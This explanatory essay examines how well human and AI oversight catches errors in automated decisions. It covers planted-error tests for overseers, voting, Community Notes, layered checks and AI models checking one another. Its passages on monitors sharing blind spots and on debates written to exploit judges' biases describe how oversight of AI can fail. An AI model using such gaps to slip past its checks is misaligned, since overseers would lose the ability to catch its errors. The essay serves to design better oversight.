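In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines what happens if courts rely on judges to review each output of such a system and decide whether to follow it. Banks concludes that the task is too big for judges alone, taking into account their skills, duties, motivations and biases. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) also argues against leaving responsibility solely with judges, who may not fully control the systems they use. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that deal with both a system's design and the review of its decisions.

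When a system estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, a judge can see that its report has the wrong address or ignores a medical emergency. But the judge can't tell from one report whether the system overestimates the risk for people who have recently moved house. Finding that out requires the outcomes of many cases, and if the judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

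Professional status is therefore good evidence of authority and of skill at the profession's usual work, but weak evidence of skill at overseeing AI. Both articles make legal and institutional arguments and don't measure how often judges miss an AI's errors. But the same gap between professional skill and skill at checking appeared among historians, who evaluated websites poorly, and among experienced radiologists, who correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

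### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green makes a broader case against these laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rely on an ability people mostly lack. Research suggests that people often can't tell when to follow an algorithm's advice and when to reject it.

Green also argues that an ineffective overseer can be worse than none. A rule requiring human oversight may let a government agency adopt a faulty algorithm it couldn't otherwise justify, because a person will have the final say. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person for the algorithm's mistakes.

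In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to adopt it. Public confidence in an overseen system is therefore poor evidence that the oversight works, though these findings don't prove that oversight laws have led agencies to buy worse systems.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people do useful work even if they are poor at spotting errors in a long series of routine decisions. Suppose hiring software confuses an applicant with someone of the same name. If she appeals and gives her date of birth, the personnel officer can correct the mistake without knowing anything about AI. Her appeal gives the officer a reason to look and information the software didn't use. People can also recognise unusual circumstances the software's designers never considered, and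 someone has to answer for the decision.

This reply gives a convincing reason to keep people involved, but each role has limits. Applicants can appeal only if they know something may be wrong. Article 26 will require many deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, which should help. Even then, nobody will appeal against a mistake in their own favour. Making the officer responsible gives her a reason to be careful, but doesn't help her detect an error that doesn't show on the screen.

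Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. To meet the second condition, agencies need a way to measure what overseers catch.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports already test their screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener has to flag it. The software then reveals that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

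An employer could test the personnel officer in the same way. It might insert a fictional application among the real ones, with the software marking the applicant as having no driving licence although the CV lists one. The officer should notice the error and correct the ranking. The employer would have to remove the fictional application before it could affect anyone's chance of a job.

The errors in a test need to resemble those the system makes. In the research on reasoning traces, a small AI monitor did much better on errors researchers had inserted than on a strong model's own mistakes. Past mistakes found through appeals or audits would make a better test, although they leave out kinds of mistake nobody has found yet.

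Some mistakes can't be planted in a test because people disagree about the right answer. For example, an employer can't easily mark the officer's choice between two equally qualified applicants as right or wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. A planted-error test can check whether the officer catches a clear breach of an agreed rule, but it can't settle which rule is fair.

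The test must also include correct decisions, so that it measures false alarms as well as errors caught. Suppose two officers each review 20 planted errors and 80 rankings known to be correct.

| | Errors caught | Correct rankings rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First officer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2.49 |
| Second officer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 1.09 |

The officers have the same detection rate, but the first is much better at telling good rankings from bad ones. A certificate that reported only the errors caught would show no difference between them.

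### Why 20 errors are too few

Both officers caught 80% of the errors, but with only 20 errors, luck has a large effect on the score. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for an officer's true detection rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 0.75 ± 0.17, or 58% to 92%. An officer who caught 16 of 20 might therefore miss anywhere from 8% to 42% of errors.

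Even if an officer caught all 20 errors, the interval would run from about 84% to 100%, so the employer couldn't be confident that the true rate was at least 90%. That confidence would require a perfect score on at least 35 errors.

With a pass mark, officers can also pass by luck. If they need 16 out of 20, an officer whose true detection rate is 70% will pass about 24% of the time, and will have a 56% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. Retakes therefore need to count towards a combined score, so that one lucky result doesn't cancel the failures.

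A longer test gives a narrower interval. Catching 160 of 200 errors gives an interval of 74% to 85%. But if one ranking in 50 is a planted error, the officer must review 10,000 rankings to see 200 errors, which would take 100 hours at 36 seconds each.

The employer could shorten the test by planting errors more often, but this can make them easier to find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Someone could therefore pass a quick test full of errors but miss a much larger share of them in ordinary work.

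Workload can affect the score too. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a planted-error test, and testers who saw the command late in a session blocked it less often. The employer should therefore run unannounced tests during normal shifts, including the busiest, and repeat them after the software or workload changes. If the officer does well on similar cases with ample time but badly on a busy afternoon, she needs a smaller caseload more than further training.

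### Whether training helps, and for how long

Practice on the task itself has the best support. In a 2008 study by Koller and colleagues, regular computer practice with X-ray images made airport screeners better at recognising prohibited items. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses in later periods when targets were rare and people got no feedback. The sessions mostly made people more willing to report a target, so an employer that adopted them would need to watch for extra false alarms.

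Tests with feedback don't always teach much. Fake phishing emails are also planted errors, and in the hospital study, the training that followed a click barely reduced later clicks. General lessons about AI may not be enough either. In the trial that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled even doctors with AI literacy training.

It isn't clear how long any benefit from training would last for people who oversee AI. Brief training has improved people's forecasts for a year or more, but forecasting is a different skill, and overseers may also lose skill by relying on the AI. A fixed interval for recertifying them, such as the three years used for airport X-ray operators, would be mostly a guess. Planting a few errors for overseers to catch throughout the year would reveal a decline sooner, although it would take a long time to tell a small drop from bad luck.

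Certifying a whole oversight arrangement is more practical than certifying each person in it. If 30 officers each face 20 planted errors and together catch 480 of the 600, the same formula gives an interval of 77% to 83%. A regulator could use that to judge whether oversight works at the actual workload, without testing each officer for 100 hours. The calculation treats the 600 results as independent, so the officers should face different errors, and the true range will be wider if their abilities vary a lot. The average could also hide a few officers who miss nearly every error, so the employer would need to retest anyone with a very low score.

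## Combining weak checks and passing hard cases on

If a company plants errors and finds that its overseers miss one in five, it can try to catch more without turning each overseer into an expert. It can have several people judge the same case and take a vote, run different kinds of check one after another, or send the hardest cases to someone better placed to judge them.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a vote beats a single judge. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, each have the same chance p of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

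P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6%), exactly four are right (25.9%) and all five are right (7.8%).

If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives a majority vote that is right 41% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. Voting can therefore reduce accuracy on questions that fool most people. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, people judging a trained model's arguments were right 41.5% of the time.

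Judges can also make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, points out that secret voting stops people from influencing one another but doesn't stop a misleading witness from influencing them all. Suppose the evidence is clear in 60% of cases, where each judge is right 90% of the time, and misleading in the other 40%, where each is right 15% of the time. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five is right only 61% of the time, instead of the 68% it would reach if their errors were independent. A thousand judges would do no better, because they would get nearly every clear case right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

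### Lay people as fact-checkers

Votes can work well when the organisers choose who rates what. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of news articles from the headline and opening alone. Facebook supplied the 207 articles, which its software had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each one.

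The professionals' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating from eight lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and told who had published the article, correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. Individuals often misjudged headlines even when the group did well.

The crowd's ratings were compared with the average of three professionals' ratings, which is less noisy than any one professional's. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated with each of theirs at 0.62 would correlate with their average at about 0.72, so the result does not show that 22 amateurs beat a professional. The crowd still came impressively close for people who spent 36 seconds on each article, and ten of them cost about $0.90 per article.

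The crowd did worse on articles that divided the professionals. Among articles on which all three professionals agreed, a crowd of 26 had at least a 90% chance of rating a random true article above a random untrue one. Among the rest, the chance was 74% to 78%. Choosing better-informed raters roughly halved the number needed to match the professionals' agreement with each other, but didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26.

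### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and publishes a note if enough other users rate it helpful. Meta now has a similar system. Unlike the people in the experiment, these raters are volunteers who choose what to rate.

A simple vote would let the larger political side win, so X's software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the central formula:

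predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater is. The product f_u × f_n is large when the rater's general viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. X publishes the note only if i_n reaches 0.40.

The software also pulls i_n towards zero when there are few ratings, as if each note started with about nine ratings of zero. A note with nine real ratings therefore needs an average of about 0.80, after adjusting for generosity and viewpoint, while one with 90 needs only 0.44. This protects against a few friends getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met the other main conditions, and found that a third would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had.

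X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then most people who will see the post have seen it. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, estimate that a note cuts later reposts by 61%. An independent audit, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimates the reduction at 46%. But Chuai and colleagues found that half of a post's reposts in its first 36 hours typically came within about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. Notes therefore prevented only 14.9% of all reposts, even on posts that received one. The figure would have been 52% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

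Hard cases get the least help. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 vaccine posts that someone had proposed a note for. Survey participants judged how believable each post was and how hard it would be to check. Of the posts that seemed easy to check, 10.5% got a published note, compared with 4.6% of those that seemed both plausible and hard to check. Users wrote as many notes for the hard posts, but fewer people rated those notes. The real gap may be larger, because participants often disagreed about which posts were hard, and that would tend to hide a difference.

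Evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections also suggests low coverage. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the posts it had identified as spreading false election claims, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard chose the sample, so this isn't an estimate for all false posts. The finding fits with research across 13 countries, cited in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which found that the system leaves too much polarising content uncorrected around elections. A rule that requires agreement between opponents will tend to leave such content uncorrected.

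Meta's users published more notes than this might suggest, but many were not corrections. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes collected from the month before the vote. A quarter were about politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) had reported in September that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

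AI has made notes on X quicker to write, but raters with different views must still agree before a note appears, so the raters are the bottleneck. Reporting listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* found that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. According to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), X itself runs the six most prolific bots.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule published about 36,000 notes that X's own rule had not, and a separate group of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. On notes that both rules published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, because any rule based on ratings has to wait for people to submit them.

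The system also depends on independent raters. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, advises the company to initially exclude countries with a history of large disinformation networks, because coordinated accounts could fake agreement. Notes also often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). If platforms stop paying for that work, contributors may lose some of their best evidence.

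### Layers that miss the same things

In a vote, several checkers do the same job, but layers can do different jobs. For example, a scanner can look for known attacks, a model can read the command, and a person can decide whether to approve it. If each layer can stop a harmful action on its own, the action gets through only when all of them miss it. If two layers make unrelated mistakes, their combined miss rate is the product of their miss rates, m₁ × m₂, so two layers that each miss 20% of harmful actions would together miss 4%.

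If the layers tend to miss the same things, the rate is higher:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated. The table shows the result for two layers that each miss 20%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic for AI models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models from five families judge the same claims and found that their errors correlated at about that level. The researchers also tried probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With probes, two models wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, down from 13.3%, because the probes were more accurate, not because their mistakes were more independent.

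Using better models doesn't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate, or share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A company that checks one model with another from the same developer may get much less protection than their separate test scores suggest.

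Human and AI layers can also miss the same cases, as people and the classifier did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. The best way to find these shared misses is to run both layers on the same harmful cases and count how many get past both.

Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 9.75% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95²). The people who handle these interruptions may then start approving everything.

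### One model checking another

Overlap is less of a problem when models have learned different things. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a check that takes little compute. One model answers a question, and a second model calculates how unlikely each word of that answer is. In their example, a model wrongly answers that the US entered the Second World War in 1942. A model from another family gives "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error.

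For an answer that is a single token, the score is 1 divided by the probability the second model assigns to it. A probability of 50% gives a score of 2, and 1% gives 100. For longer answers, the score is a kind of average over all the tokens.

On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, this score ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time, on average. The first model's own uncertainty did so only about 60% of the time, because it is low when the model is confidently wrong. The second model didn't have to be much better at the test than the first. Some of the best results came from models of similar size from different families.

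But models of similar size didn't always have similar skill. In one of the strongest pairs, both models had about 7 billion parameters, but the checker got 72% of the questions right and the model it checked got 56%. Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, so the study doesn't show that a weak model can supervise a strong one.

On TriviaQA, where models have to produce the answer themselves, a stronger checker helped. The score was right 78% of the time for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 59% for pairs with a small gap. Two models of similar size may lack the same facts, in which case the second has no basis for rating the first one's mistake as unlikely. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy, the score was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

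A company that can afford it may do better to have the second model answer the question too and compare the answers. On school maths problems, disagreement between the two answers identified errors far better than the cheap score did (90% compared with 62%).

### Choosing what the expert sees

Experts are scarce, so a system has to decide which cases they see. The simplest rule, described in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), is to act automatically when a model is confident enough and otherwise pass the case to a suitable expert.

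In this invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful, and an expert has time to review 100. The expert catches 90% of the harmful cases they see, and the system lets everything else through. In the second row of the table, a model ranks the cases by risk, and its top 100 include 35 of the harmful ones.

| How the 100 cases are chosen | Harmful cases reviewed | Caught | Missed |
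| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 5 | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| By the model's ranking | 35 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| By a perfect ranking | 50 | 45 | 5 |

For the same amount of work, the expert catches seven times as many harmful cases with the model's ranking as with a random sample. Of the 18.5 harmful cases that still get through, 15 never reach the expert, so training the expert further would do little to reduce the total.

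Sending the expert more cases could mean that fewer harmful ones are caught. Suppose the top 200 cases contain 42 harmful ones, but the expert has to rush and catches only 60% of them. That is about 25, fewer than when the expert reviewed only 100 cases. An overloaded expert may need a shorter list, or a rule that cases stay on hold until someone has looked at them.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

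A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the example, 15 of the 900 cases the expert never sees are harmful, or about 1.7%. If the model's confidence that each case was harmless had been at least 99%, it would have been overconfident, and an operator relying on it would have expected at most nine harmful cases.

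Calibration alone isn't enough, either. A model that assigned all 1,000 cases a 95% probability of being harmless would be perfectly calibrated, since 950 of them are harmless, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which 100 to review.

The best way to choose which cases to send to an expert depends on how the AI's confidence is wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on how people interpret an AI's confidence, used versions that were overconfident, underconfident or reversed, meaning that the AI was right more often when it reported low confidence. If the expert sees only cases below a fixed confidence threshold, an overconfident model sends too few and an underconfident one sends too many. If the model still ranks the cases correctly, the operator can solve both problems by sending the 100 cases with the lowest confidence, however high or low those values are. With reversed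 confidence, that would send the expert the safest cases, so a random sample would be better.

Gorbett and Jana's experiments show how much the choice of signal matters. They passed some of a weaker model's questions to a stronger one and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two this closed, averaged over every possible number of questions passed on. Choosing questions at random would close 50% of the gap. On the multiple-choice questions, choosing by the weaker model's own uncertainty closed only 55%, and choosing by the second model's surprise closed 80%.

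People's confidence can be an equally poor guide. Confident judges were more often right in Carro and colleagues' debates. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where some debates were written to exploit a bias, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A system that asks for a second opinion only when the first person feels unsure would miss those mistakes.

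Which expert gets the case also matters. In an image-recognition experiment, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a system that learned each expert's strengths with one that picked an expert at random whenever the model's confidence fell below 50%. The experts chosen by the learning system were substantially more accurate. The researchers had built these "experts" from real people's labels and added errors outside each one's speciality, so differences between real experts may be harder to learn. Sometimes the best person to ask is the user rather than a specialist. If a user asks an agent to delete old branches, for example, only that user knows which ones they meant.

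Passing a case on won't help if the next checker makes the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. Passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

Learning from experts' decisions is difficult too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where experts have limited capacity and their feedback arrives late and covers only some cases. An operator who reviews only the cases that look riskiest won't find out about the harmful ones that look safe. If the expert can review 100 cases in each batch of 1,000, reserving ten of those reviews for a random sample of the 910 cases that look less risky would help, but slowly. If 17 of those 910 were harmful, the sample would find about one of them every five batches.

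### A procedure for designers

Suppose a company is designing an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. The agent shows each payment to the user and sends it after 24 hours unless the user objects. The main danger is a fake invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but has a criminal's bank details.

The company should start by measuring the skill curve on real users. It gives them a short test on invoice fraud, then plants fake invoices among the real ones in their ordinary work, with the payments disabled. It also counts how many genuine invoices they reject. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

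| User | Fake invoices stopped | Genuine invoices rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score on the test | 80% | 4% |
| Medium score | 45% | 5% |
| Low score | 15% | 5% |
| Doesn't respond | 0% | 0% |

The next step is to find the minimum protection the safeguard gives, which here is zero because the agent pays if the user does nothing. If low scorers catch most of the fakes when given a warning and plenty of time, the company should reduce the number of prompts before paying for training.

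The agent should, by default, hold irreversible actions until they have been checked. A bank transfer to a criminal is often impossible to recover, so the agent should hold any payment to new bank details until the supplier confirms them through a phone number already on file. Neither silence nor a click on "approve" should replace that confirmation. This will delay payments to suppliers who really have changed banks. Actions that are easy to undo, such as sorting invoices into categories, can go ahead without a prompt, so users can give more attention to the few that matter.

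If the floor is still too low, the company can add a second check or pass the riskiest payments to its own fraud team. It should then test all the layers together on the same fake invoices and count how many get past every layer, because multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

Finally, the company should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because users may approve mistakes that they would have caught before. It can use the old set of fake invoices to check whether users have become less careful, and examples of the new model's own mistakes to check whether they can catch those too. If low scorers catch fewer errors than they did with the old model, the company should delay the release, even if the average has improved.
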